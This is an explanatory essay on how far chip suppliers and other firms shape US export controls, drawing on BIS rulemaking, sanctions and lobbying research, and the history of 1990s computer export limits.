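# Whether suppliers can shape the design and enforcement of export controls

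## How export controls are made, and where suppliers can affect them

Export controls are legal rules that ban or set conditions on the sale or transfer of goods, software or technology to certain countries, users or uses. The most disputed ones today cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The leading example is advanced computer chips, which train commercial artificial intelligence (AI) models but can also help to design weapons, so the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most American controls on civilian technology. It writes the rules, grants or refuses licences (permits for specific exports, often with conditions) and investigates breaches.

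Export controls apply to goods and technology, while sanctions target people, companies and governments and can forbid almost any dealing with them, including payments. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs most US sanctions, and BIS does not treat that office's interpretations as binding on BIS rules.

A supplier is a company that sells controlled products or services: a chip designer such as Nvidia, a chip manufacturer, a maker of chipmaking equipment or servers, or a cloud provider. BIS depends on these companies because they know what their products can do and who buys them, and because their strength in world markets gives American controls much of their force. But controls also reduce their sales. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) says that Congress and the executive branch have found it hard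 for decades to balance security and competitiveness. How much suppliers can influence that balance depends on which stage of the process they try to affect and what leverage they have.

### What a control can attach to

An item-based control covers a specific technology, regardless of who in the restricted country wants to buy it. An end-user control covers a named buyer, and an end-use control covers a purpose, such as military work. Khan's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (2020) explains that controls on users and uses can cover goods that are not on any technology list. The Bureau of Industry and Security often combines these types. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) imposed one licence requirement on certain advanced chips and another on certain items intended for a supercomputer in China.

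The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which companies may not sell controlled items without a licence. In 2018 BIS added Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of memory chips, over the alleged theft of trade secrets from its American competitor Micron. According to Khan, staff of the American equipment maker Applied Materials left Fujian Jinhua's new $6 billion plant on the day of the announcement. Engineers from other equipment companies followed, and Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019. Several American equipment suppliers lost a customer, while Micron was left with one fewer competitor, so the industry had no single interest in the listing.

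The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, even if they never pass through the United States. In 2020 BIS used a version of this rule to stop factories anywhere in the world from using American tools to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

BIS can also write to a single company instead of issuing a general rule. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code allows it to tell a person "individually by specific notice" that an export needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect quickly, and BIS does not have to publish it. Officials and the supplier then deal with each other directly, with little outside scrutiny of what either side asks for.

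### From the statute to the rule

Congress set the terms for export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the Act, as codified, the government should use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as security or foreign policy requires. Congress also stated in the Act that national security depends on American leadership in science and manufacturing, that this leadership depends on companies that can compete in global markets, and that controls are generally less effective when one country imposes them on goods widely available elsewhere. Because Congress wrote these main supplier arguments into law, officials who follow the Act have to weigh a chip company's competitiveness even if no one lobbies them.

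The Act gives suppliers fewer procedural protections. Most American agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider comments before it takes effect, and companies can sue an agency that skips these steps. In the U.S. Code, Congress exempted most export control work from those requirements and from the ordinary provisions on judicial review, though it required advance notice of rule changes to one committee in each chamber. A supplier that dislikes a draft therefore has a weak position in court and a strong reason to go to officials, members of Congress or the White House.

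Suppliers can approach several government bodies about export controls. The Commerce Secretary draws up the lists of controlled items and restricted users in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have different priorities. The Secretary also appoints technical advisory committees, through which industry specialists advise BIS on what a product does and how to describe it in a rule.

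BIS consulted its advisory committees before issuing the AI chip controls in October 2022, but it issued them as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect without a prior proposal and is open to comment afterwards. It received 43 comments on 78 topics and answered them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). One commenter wanted BIS to return to consulting industry first, arguing that the government does not fully understand commercial supply chains and technologies. BIS agreed that consultation reduces unintended effects, but said that a six-month delay before the 2022 rule took effect would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components.

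Several comments concerned the 2022 rule's performance measure, which counted trillions of operations per second. Commenters pointed out that the rule did not define an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition. Two engineers could therefore measure the same chip and disagree about whether it needed a licence. BIS agreed and worked out a replacement with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee. They considered a practical guide to the old formula but decided that a simpler formula would be better.

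### Total processing performance, worked out for one chip

The replacement is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations (the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles). BIS writes the formula as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip. The formula includes a 2 because each "Mac", a multiplication followed by an addition, counts as two operations.

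Take the H100, an Nvidia chip for AI data centres. NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers in the version known as SXM. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and TPP does not count the shortcut. Without it the values are half as large, as the documentation for a German university's computing cluster, Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, notes. So:

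- 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second
- 1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit figures give the same result, because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. The H100's result is more than three times the 2023 rule's main threshold of 4,800.

The arithmetic is easy with the right inputs, which the supplier has. A customer who needed the TPP of a small Nvidia computing module for export purposes asked on the company's developer forum, in a thread titled *Looking for the TPP (Total Processing Performance) for Nvidia Jetson TX2*. The first reply was that the matter needed internal discussion, and the next referred the customer to a distributor, who had already said they did not know. BIS has more authority than a customer, and the Act lets it demand information, but it still starts from what the manufacturer reports.

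### What the comments changed

Helping with the performance measure is a form of influence, but it did not loosen the control. The same 2023 rule covered more chips than its predecessor. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 thresholds by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and selling the redesigned products in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS then controlled those chips too, and added a test of performance density (computing power relative to chip area) so that buyers could not get the same total computing power from a larger number of small chips. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now needed a licence for China if it was dense enough. The redesign had given Nvidia about a year of sales, a larger effect than any of the 43 comments can be shown to have had.

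Most of the requests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) granted were to clarify the rule or correct mistakes. It replaced a vague catch-all clause with nine named product categories, after commenters said their compliance systems could not handle the original. It removed an unintended restriction on technical data, and confirmed that published research fell outside the limits on what Americans may do to support Chinese chipmaking. BIS conceded much less on the reach of the rule. It refused to narrow the foreign direct product rule, although commenters said that foreign manufacturers would otherwise design American parts out of their products. It also refused to waive the licence requirement for supplying restricted Chinese chip and supercomputer projects with spare parts and repairs for older equipment. When one commenter suggested that companies' own compliance programmes reduced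 the need for new controls, BIS replied that such programmes are designed to follow rules as written and cannot replace them.

Some comments favoured looser rules, but one warned that Chinese users could get round the control by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. BIS shared the concern and asked for further comments on how to address it.

### Licences, checks after sale and penalties

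When a rule requires a licence, BIS can still grant many licences or few. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for applications to send the controlled chips to China and a presumption of approval for most other countries it covered, with an exception for companies headquartered in China. Officials from other departments take part in licensing decisions, and Congress has asked for decisions generally within 30 days. The applicant supplies much of the information in the file. For example, under the Export Administration Regulations as they stood in August 2026, a company that wanted a licence for AI chips had to calculate the shipment's total TPP itself.

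Licensing policy can change substantially over the years without any change in the statute. BIS removed licence requirements for much of American technology trade with China partly "in response to business pressures to pursue market opportunities in China", according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS, 2020). This is an unusually direct statement of supplier influence for an official source. In the same sentence, CRS also attributes the change to the technologies having become more widely available, and it does not indicate how much each factor contributed.

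After the sale, BIS can inspect buyers and check that the goods are where they should be. It has had difficulty doing so in China, so it relies on what exporters know about their customers. A company is generally liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its product was going to a forbidden use. The Congressional Research Service notes that this "knowledge" standard limits companies' liability for what buyers do.

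A company's compliance capacity, meaning the staff, data and technical means it has to follow a control and detect breaches of it, helps determine what the government demands. One commenter on the 2022 rule observed that a Chinese customer could buy an ordinary computer installation and later upgrade it into a supercomputer with parts from someone else. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that it did not expect exporters to collect signed statements from every computer user in China, only to evaluate the information that reaches them in the normal course of business. The government's demands can also increase. In November 2026, BIS began to expect exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their own customers (National Law Review, 2026).

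Companies that break the rules face civil and criminal penalties. Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, sold to a Chinese military university from 2015 to 2021, although BIS had put the university on the Entity List in 2015. Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025, four years after the last sale, and the Congressional Research Service puts the penalties at about $213 million.

Suppliers' influence is easier to detect in the text of a rule than in licensing or enforcement. Rules are public, so anyone can compare two versions. Licensing data is mostly confidential by law, to protect business secrets, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a supplier persuaded officials to approve a licence. The causes of weak enforcement are even harder to identify. If BIS never opens a case, the reason may be pressure from a company, a shortage of inspectors or a lack of evidence.

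### How to tell whether suppliers made the difference

A claim that suppliers shaped a control needs answers to four questions:

1. What did the suppliers want, and did they all want the same thing?
2. What did they do about it?
3. What did the government then change, in the text, in licences or in enforcement?
4. What else could explain the change?

The last question is the strongest reason to doubt simple accounts of supplier influence, because other actors may explain the outcome. The target country may have retaliated, or a president may have wanted the change anyway. Allied governments may have refused to accept a stricter rule, or asked for a better-aligned one. A rival company may have lobbied on the other side.

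In 2025, BIS told makers of chip design software that they needed a licence to sell in China, then withdrew the requirement in July. The companies presumably wanted the withdrawal. But China had just agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies, and the Congressional Research Service links the withdrawal to that agreement. China's control over the magnets is enough to explain the result. The companies' efforts may have helped, for instance by getting the withdrawal included among the concessions offered to China, but we cannot tell that from the outcome alone.

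Lobbying spending and meeting counts are poor substitutes for these answers. American lobbying disclosures list topics but not positions. congress.wiki's *2025 first_quarter Filing* (2025) covers the Entity List, export licences, the AI chip rules and several bills, and it would look much the same whether the filer had won or lost on all of them. Companies also spend more when a harsh rule is coming, so heavy lobbying may coincide with tighter controls without having caused them. Officials invite suppliers in because they need technical facts, as BIS did with TPP, so frequent meetings may reflect the government's need for information rather than suppliers' influence.

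The opposite mistake is to count only lobbying. If officials drop a draft rule because it would wreck a chip company's revenue, the company has affected the rule without asking, and its influence won't appear on any disclosure form.

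## What models and statistical studies say about firms' influence

Political scientists have built formal models of how companies influence governments without asking for anything, and other researchers have analysed thousands of requests for tariff relief to measure the effect of lobbying. Very little of this work is directly about export controls. The models are mostly about sanctions, which many scholars define broadly enough to include the Entity List, and the best data come from a tariff programme.

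### Why a government may not enforce its own sanctions

A government that imposes sanctions depends on its firms to stop trading with the target. *Imposing Sanctions* (Morgan and Bapat, 2003) models when a firm obeys sanctions law and when it evades it. *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (Bapat and Kwon, 2014) examines when the government is willing to enforce the law against its own firms. It considers four parties: the government imposing the sanction (the "sender"), the sender's firm, the target state, and the foreign competitors who would pick up the firm's customers.

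Suppose a sanction is in force and a firm keeps selling to the target. If the government punishes the firm, the target comes under more pressure, but the firm loses market share to foreign competitors. If the government does not punish it, the firm keeps its customers and the sanction is ineffective. A target that foresees this has a reason to give in only if it expects the sanction to be both painful and enforced.

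According to the course notes *Sanctions Enforcement*, the sender has no leverage if it trades too little with the target. If the two countries trade a great deal, the sender's firms have too much to lose and are unlikely to comply. Sanctions are most likely to succeed in between, when the sender's firm holds a moderate share of the target's market. But a target in that position tends to concede before any sanction begins, so sanctions come into force mainly where conditions for success are poor.

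Here is an invented example (none of the figures are Bapat and Kwon's). A country spends $10 billion a year on a certain machine, and the sender wants it to give up some policy. Assume that:

- every dollar of purchases that a ban really stops costs the target one dollar, in delays and worse substitutes
- giving up the policy would cost the target $3 billion
- the sender will sacrifice up to $5 billion of its firm's sales, all of which would go to foreign competitors
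- if the target refuses, the sender announces the ban anyway, because backing down in public would be embarrassing.

| Firm's share of the target's market | Sales at stake | Does the sender enforce? | Loss the target expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | Yes | $1 billion | Target refuses, and the ban fails |
| 40% | $4 billion | Yes | $4 billion | Target concedes to the threat, and no ban follows |
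| 80% | $8 billion | No | Almost nothing | Target refuses, and the ban fails |

The threat works only at 40%, where no ban takes effect. A researcher who counted only the bans in force would therefore see two failures and conclude that bans never work. At 80%, the firm escapes enforcement without hiring lobbyists, because the government is unwilling to lose the firm's sales.

Bapat and Kwon tested the implications of their model on the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data set. It records threats as well as sanctions in force, and the test requires both because some threats succeed without sanctions being imposed. But data on whole sanctions episodes can at best link outcomes to patterns of trade, and can't show whether an official decided not to act against a particular company.

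A later article by Bapat and colleagues addresses enforcement more directly. It covers American enforcement actions in support of the sanctions on Iran from 2003 to 2014 and models how the United States polices banks. They hypothesized that enforcement should be tougher when the dollar is strong relative to other ways of settling payments, since a bank then has little chance of doing without it, and the data supported this. For chips, this would mean that Washington polices its suppliers harder when Chinese buyers have no other source. The finding also qualifies the 80% row above, because a large market share makes a government much more reluctant to enforce controls when competitors could take that share than when there are none.

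Prominence does not protect a company from fines either. WITA, a Washington trade association, summarises research on the Treasury's sanctions office in which high-profile firms paid larger penalties than obscure ones, partly because their cases attract news coverage. But that office is separate from BIS, and the size of fines is not evidence about cases that were never opened. *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* points out that there is little research on enforcement in general.

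Bapat and Kwon's model only partly fits the chip controls. They define success by what the target concedes, but the United States restricted AI chips in 2022 mainly to deny China a capability, and it did not offer to lift the rule in exchange for concessions. Their account of bargaining is therefore less relevant here, though the design software controls that Washington withdrew in 2025 are closer to it. The enforcement dilemma applies much better, because a government that wants to deny chips to China still has to decide how much of its own suppliers' revenue to give up.

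### When a ban creates competitors

In *A Model of the Chip War*, Park (2021) considered competitors who are not yet in the market when the ban begins. Park had in mind Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports to South Korea of chipmaking materials over which Japan had a monopoly. By Park's account, the Korean companies ended up buying from new suppliers.

The model has one dominant supplier, two potential competitors with worse technology, and two manufacturers that buy from the dominant supplier. Before any ban, a manufacturer can threaten to help a competitor into the market. In simplified form, the threat is worth

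Π / (1 − β) − R_U − R_D

where Π is the manufacturer's profit in each period with the competitor's product, β is the weight it gives to the next period's profit compared with this one's, R_U is the cost of upgrading the competitor's factory and R_D is the cost of adapting its own. Take β = 0.9 as an arbitrary value: a profit of 1 per period is then worth 10 in total, so the switch pays if the two investments together cost less than 10. A competitor whose technology falls below a certain cut-off isn't viable, because the investment would never pay. If the threat is credible, the dominant supplier cuts its price just enough to keep the manufacturer, and the competitor stays out.

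Then the supplier's government bans sales to one of the manufacturers, so the dominant supplier can no longer make it a counter-offer. The cut-off manufacturer and a viable competitor share the cost of the upgrade, and the competitor can charge a profitable price while the ban lasts. The upgrade is already paid for when the ban ends, so the competitor stays and prices fall. The dominant supplier loses all its profit from the cut-off manufacturer and some of its profit from the other one, which can now bargain too. A longer ban can hurt the dominant supplier more, because it gives competitors that were not viable before time to earn back their investment.

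The ban is effective if there is no viable competitor, or if nearly all the viable ones join it. The manufacturer then loses all its profits while the ban lasts. In Park's model, two viable alternatives outside the ban are enough to leave the target better off, so whether an American control works depends heavily on allied governments and their companies. Drezner (2000) reached a compatible conclusion, that sanctions by several countries fail because private traders break them and governments backslide, and much less because of bargaining problems.

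Chip companies make a similar argument when they warn BIS that foreign manufacturers will redesign their products to avoid American parts. Park also explains that officials find this warning hard to check because a competitor's viability depends on investment plans and the buyer's alternatives, which companies know about and governments mostly don't. Suppliers also have an interest in overstating how close their competitors are.

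The model is quite stylised. The dominant supplier produces at no cost, so it gains nothing by looking for other customers when it loses one, and Park accepts that realistic costs would make it less vulnerable. Economies of scale, which are large in chipmaking, keep newcomers out before a ban but help them gain volume during one. In a footnote, Park expects that the market leader would eventually drive the newcomers out again, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of permanent damage.

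Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared foreign companies on the Entity List with companies outside it, and found that listing causes significant falls in revenue, employment and assets on average. This is compatible with Park's result, which holds only for buyers with viable alternatives and places most of the gain after the ban ends. But a supplier who claims that a control will only help its targets needs to show why its own product is an exception.

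### What lobbying achieved in the China tariffs

Neither model includes lobbying. The best evidence on lobbying comes from the tariffs that the first Trump administration placed on nearly all imports from China, starting in 2018. Companies could ask the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) to exclude a product from the tariffs, and both the requests and the decisions were public. Unlike lobbying disclosures, the requests show each company's position, and USTR either granted or denied each one.

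Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, examined all 52,746 requests from 2018 to 2020. USTR granted 6,817 of them (12.9%). The rate was over 33% for each of the first two rounds of tariffs and under 7% for the last two. They identified firms that had lobbied by searching disclosure reports for mentions of the tariffs or China, removing irrelevant results by hand, and matching the rest to the requesting firms. They compared requests from firms that had lobbied on the tariffs with those from firms that had not, adjusting for factors such as the tariff round, firm size, industry and whether the product was available elsewhere.

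Lobbying raised a firm's chance of getting an exclusion by 10 to 16 percentage points, from the usual 12.9% to roughly 20 to 30%. A firm that lobbied was therefore about twice as likely as usual to get an exclusion, or a little more, but most likely still failed to get one. Eldes and colleagues write the increases with a plain per cent sign, but they are percentage points because the regression estimates the probability directly.

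The effect of lobbying varied greatly by firm size. Among companies that produce goods, lobbying added about 4 points for small firms, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but 40 points for large firms and 45 for very large ones. When service companies are included, the effects for large and very large firms are 39 and 30 points. The gap between small firms and these two groups is therefore reliable, but the data don't reliably show which of the two had the larger effect.

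Firms that owned subsidiaries in China did much worse. Among very large goods producers, lobbying added about 50 points for those without a Chinese subsidiary and essentially nothing for those with one. In the wider sample, it added 30 points for firms without a Chinese subsidiary and 11 for firms with one. Eldes and colleagues think officials could grant only a limited number of exclusions and used them where they would protect the most American jobs and output, so a company with factories in China was a poor candidate. In their view, lobbying worked as a signal because a firm that spent time and money on a request showed that the tariff really hurt it, which USTR could not easily tell from the form. Most of the lobbying went to Congress, which had no formal part in the decision.

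Firms with strong cases may be more likely to lobby, which would exaggerate lobbying's apparent effect. The statistical controls address some of this problem, and the result held in comparisons of closely similar requests and in simulations that assumed many firms had lobbied without reporting it. But lobbying was not randomly assigned, and a firm's lawyers may know things about its chances that are not in any data set. It would be hard to explain all of a 40-point gap this way, though a 10-point gap would be easier to explain.

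Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, tell a less innocent story. They studied 7,015 requests, of which USTR approved 14.6%, and looked at what the firms had given to politicians in the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed. They measured the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, a standard way of describing a sizeable but ordinary difference between firms:

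- contributions to Republicans raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points
- contributions to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points
- spending on lobbying raised it by 2.15 points.

Fotak and colleagues conclude that the administration rewarded friends and punished opponents. Lobbying could help firms simply by informing officials, but that wouldn't explain why giving money to the opposition hurt a firm's chances. They estimate that without political spending there would have been about 930 approvals in their sample instead of 1,024. The difference is a net figure, because spending won approvals for some firms and lost them for others. Requests that met USTR's published criteria were also more likely to be approved, so politics distorted the process but did not fully determine the outcomes. For the median firm, an approval was worth about $51 million in market value.

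Eldes and colleagues looked for favouritism towards Republican donors and did not find it. Their result and that of Fotak and colleagues could both be true, because the studies tested different things. Fotak and colleagues asked whether donors won more often, and measured donations relative to a company's assets. Eldes and colleagues asked whether lobbying worked better for donors, in a much larger set of requests that came mostly from private companies. The lobbying estimate of Fotak and colleagues also stopped being statistically significant once they took account of how many people a firm employed, which fits the idea that officials considered jobs when deciding on requests.

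The most useful comparison for export controls is the administration's 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, for which the Commerce Department, BIS's parent department, handled exemption requests. Fotak and colleagues matched 14,671 of these requests to publicly traded firms. They found that outcomes were related to the official criteria but not to firms' political contributions or lobbying. They credit oversight: the department published requests and objections, it consulted other agencies, and an inspector general monitored the process, whereas the exemption process for tariffs on Chinese goods had no effective outside check.

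That may be right, but another possible explanation is that Commerce approved almost 89% of the matched metal requests. When nearly every firm gets an exemption, political spending can do little to improve a firm's chances. It might have mattered in a programme that had the same inspector general but approved fewer requests.

### Chip companies with and without factories

The tariff studies could assume they knew what each firm wanted, since every applicant wanted the same thing. Chip companies' wishes are harder to infer. *American Firm Response to U.S.-China Technological Competition* (Leung, 2023) studies the 30 largest publicly traded American chip companies and argues that their interests depend on whether they own factories. Eleven, including Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, were "fabless", meaning they design chips and pay others to make them. Ten, including Intel and Texas Instruments, both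 designed and made their own. The rest were mostly equipment makers.

Fabless chip companies, which have no factories of their own, earned an average of 48.4% of their revenue from China in 2021, compared with 26.3% for companies with factories. Companies with factories also stood to gain from the rivalry with China. They were well placed to benefit from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which offered $52 billion in subsidies and more than $24 billion in tax credits for chip manufacturing and research. Leung calls this gain a "security rent". Intel pledged $43 billion of new investment, Texas Instruments $42 billion and Micron $35 billion, while no fabless company announced a new plant.

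To see whether this affected the companies' attitudes, Leung examined the words around each mention of China (2,869 mentions) and of export controls (935) in 145 of their annual and quarterly reports from 2022 and 2023. The method, called word embedding, represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. These lists can then show whether "China" is closer to words like "risk" or "adverse" in one group's reports than in the other's.

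Leung expected companies with factories to differ from those without, and they did in how they discussed China as a market. Those with factories wrote in less gloomy terms, especially if they had also announced new investment. But the two groups wrote about export controls in almost the same way, both using words like "tariff", "stricter" and "impose" near mentions of the controls.

I would not put much weight on the tone of these reports, and Leung also cautions that such statements may mean little. Securities law forbids misleading statements, which makes the reports more truthful than a press release but also encourages lawyers to list every risk in stock phrases. Part of the contrast over China comes from lawsuits. The passage most typical of a company with factories was Micron's account of a patent complaint by Fujian Jinhua, the Chinese memory maker that BIS had put on the Entity List.

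The revenue figures are more solid. They give fabless companies a stronger reason to resist controls on chips, although a reason to resist is not the same as resistance through lobbyists. Nvidia, the largest company in the group, reported only $90,000 of lobbying in the last quarter of 2022, its first such report in years according to Leung. By then it was already offering Chinese customers the A800, the redesigned chip that fell outside the new rule. Anyone who measured its influence on the control by lobbying expenditure would have found almost none. (The later split between chipmakers and cloud companies over the bills in Congress follows a different line, between sellers and buyers of chips.)

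In a separate study of how lobbying affects what legislators say, Leung found that companies complaining of discrimination or stolen intellectual property in China spread anti-trade rhetoric among the legislators they lobbied. Companies that profited from China were less effective and could neither quiet the critics nor get others to speak up for trade. Together with the penalty for Chinese subsidiaries in the tariff data, this suggests that depending on China gives a company more reason to lobby but makes its lobbying less persuasive.

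### How far this carries over to export licences

The 10 to 16 points found for tariff exclusions should not be applied to export licences, although in both cases a company asks an agency for an exception to a rule aimed at China and officials decide case by case. A tariff exclusion loses the government some revenue and makes its policy somewhat less consistent, but a bad licence can put a controlled chip in a military laboratory, so officials have a reason to refuse even a large employer. Several departments review licence applications, which makes the process closer to the one for steel than to the one at USTR. The China penalty also has no clear counterpart, since everyone who applies to sell to China has business there.

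The size effect seems more likely to carry over to export controls. If officials protected large employers when granting tariff relief, they have at least as much reason to protect a company whose research budget they consider a national asset. The export control statute also requires them to consider economic effects. But this is an inference from one programme under one administration, and Fotak and colleagues warn against assuming that other administrations would behave the same way.

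Licensing records could settle the question of firms' influence, but they are mostly confidential. Even the totals would be hard to interpret, because companies that expect a refusal may never apply. A high approval rate can therefore reflect either lenient officials or discouraged applicants, a problem that the tariff data largely avoid. Licences can also come with conditions, so "approved" is a much vaguer outcome than it was for a tariff.

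Newer work studies export controls directly, but it examines how firms respond to them rather than how firms influence them. Bai and Li (2026), in *Navigating Targeted Sanctions*, followed 545 American companies from 2015 to 2023 to see how Huawei's suppliers and potential suppliers reacted after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. The listing restricted trade with Huawei without ending it, so suppliers could stay or leave, and other firms could start selling to it. Suppliers with many other customers in Huawei's industry were more likely to leave, and outsiders with little debt were more likely to enter. A company's lobbying spending predicted neither choice.

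If lobbying money had bought access to Huawei, the big spenders would probably have stayed or entered, so the finding is weak evidence against that idea. It is weak because some sales needed no licence and because Bai and Li observed companies' commercial behaviour, not which licences they sought or received. The study does not test whether suppliers got the rule itself changed.

Bai and Li's study is more informative about the losses that suppliers cite when they argue against a control. Companies that left Huawei and companies that stayed both did about as well as their peers, as far as the data can show. The new entrants did better, with a return on assets 4 to 5 percentage points higher. Bai and Li contrast this with earlier research based on share prices, which found that the stock returns of American companies supplying sanctioned Chinese technology firms fell by 2.2%. Investors may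 have feared more damage than the suppliers later suffered. These results are averages, however, and the companies that left were the ones that had alternatives. The results may not apply to a chip designer that earns half its revenue in China and faces a ban on its main product.

Surveys of applicants are an alternative to official licensing records. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports a survey of American technology exporters about their experience with BIS. CSIS reached them through the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members want faster licences. The answers can show where applicants run into delays, but not whether officials treated an influential company better than an obscure one selling the same chip to the same customer.

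## Computers and encryption in the 1990s

During the Cold War, the United States could use the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to stop a French or Japanese company from selling a computer to the Soviet Union. CoCom began work in 1949 and came to include Japan and most NATO countries. Members met in Paris to agree on lists of banned technologies, and each could block another's sale. Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, describe CoCom as an informal arrangement that never became a treaty. Some companies evaded its controls. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, for example, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery that American investigators linked to quieter submarine propellers.

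CoCom closed in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia, names no target and leaves every licence to the national government concerned. A member may even make a sale that another member has just refused, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, point out. The United States had lost its veto, so American companies could argue more plausibly that a refused licence would hand the order to a foreign rival. (Washington now negotiates its chip controls with a few allies directly.)

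The end of CoCom can't be the main reason the United States relaxed its controls on supercomputers. The United States and Japan, the two main producers, had coordinated their supercomputer sales under a separate agreement since 1984, and that agreement outlived CoCom. When Washington raised the agreement's control level to 2,000 million operations per second in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own level only to 1,500. Japan, home to America's main competitors, therefore wanted tighter controls than the United States did.

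### From 195 to 190,000

American export controls on computers measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of the total processing performance (TPP) measure now used for AI chips. MTOPS measured how fast a machine could run in theory rather than how fast it ran a given program. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence for exports of computers above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500.

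President Clinton announced a much larger change in October 1995, which took effect the following January. It sorted countries into four tiers:

- Tier 1, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada, needed no licences.
- Tier 2, including South America, South Africa and much of Southeast Asia, needed them only for the most powerful machines.
- Tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had a lower limit for civilian buyers and a lower one still for military buyers and weapons programmes.
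- Tier 4, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy practically nothing.

The limits then rose five times in less than three years.

| Announced | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
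| January 2001 | no limit | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | no limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |

*Limits in MTOPS, above which an exporter needed a licence.*

Tier 2 has no limit from 2001 because Clinton merged it into tier 1 that January, as part of changes that the government's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* dates to ten days before he left office. President Bush made the last increase. In April 2006 Commerce replaced MTOPS with a new formula and deleted the special section on high-performance computers from its regulations, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Government and industry reportedly devised the new formula together.

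### Foreign availability and machines too common to track

Computer makers relied partly on foreign availability. In export law, this means buyers in a restricted country can get comparable goods from outside the United States, without restriction and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

They also argued that mass-market computers were too widespread to control. Manufacturers had begun to build powerful computers from the same processors as ordinary workstations and personal computers, and sold them in large numbers through dealers. A buyer could add processors later or link several small machines into a cluster without telling anyone. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop surrounded by tanks, because the computer was fast enough to fall under the export rules. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS,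 about the level at which a civilian buyer in China had needed a licence in 1996. No licensing office could have tracked every such machine, and trying would have taken staff away from the few exports that mattered.

The Clinton administration relied heavily on a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart at Stanford University. The researchers concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already "uncontrollable" and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. Computer companies supplied much of their market information.

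Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, examined the decision three years later in *Export Controls* (1998). The auditors wrote that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence for its conclusion on controllability. The study named six relevant factors, such as a machine's size, price and sales channels, but gave only vague thresholds for them. For instance, the researchers put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere between 200 and several thousand. They also said that the cost of stopping leaks was no longer tolerable, but did not estimate it.

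GAO found little foreign availability either. Only three Japanese companies competed with American manufacturers worldwide, and two of them reported no sales to tier 3 countries. One German company had made a few such sales. Japan, Germany and Britain had controls much like the American ones, and the computers that China, India and Russia built themselves were few and slow. American manufacturers told GAO that they had lost no sales in tier 3 countries to foreign competitors.

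Commerce replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept, and that the relevant test was whether the machines were available around the world, whoever had made them. But most of them were American, and the Stanford researchers assumed that a model became uncontrollable after two years on open sale. On this reasoning, American companies' own sales created the argument for relaxing the controls again. The reasoning is circular but may still be correct, since a second-hand workstation in a third country is hard to trace wherever it came from. However, nobody had measured how many such machines were reaching the wrong buyers. When GAO asked for cases in which a country of concern had secretly upgraded an American computer past the limit, the agencies could not provide any.

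### Fewer licences and more duties for exporters

The US Commerce Department's approvals of computer licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in fiscal year 1997. It had refused only one application in 1995, so the old system had burdened companies mainly with delays and paperwork. From January 1996 to September 1997, companies shipped 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licences.

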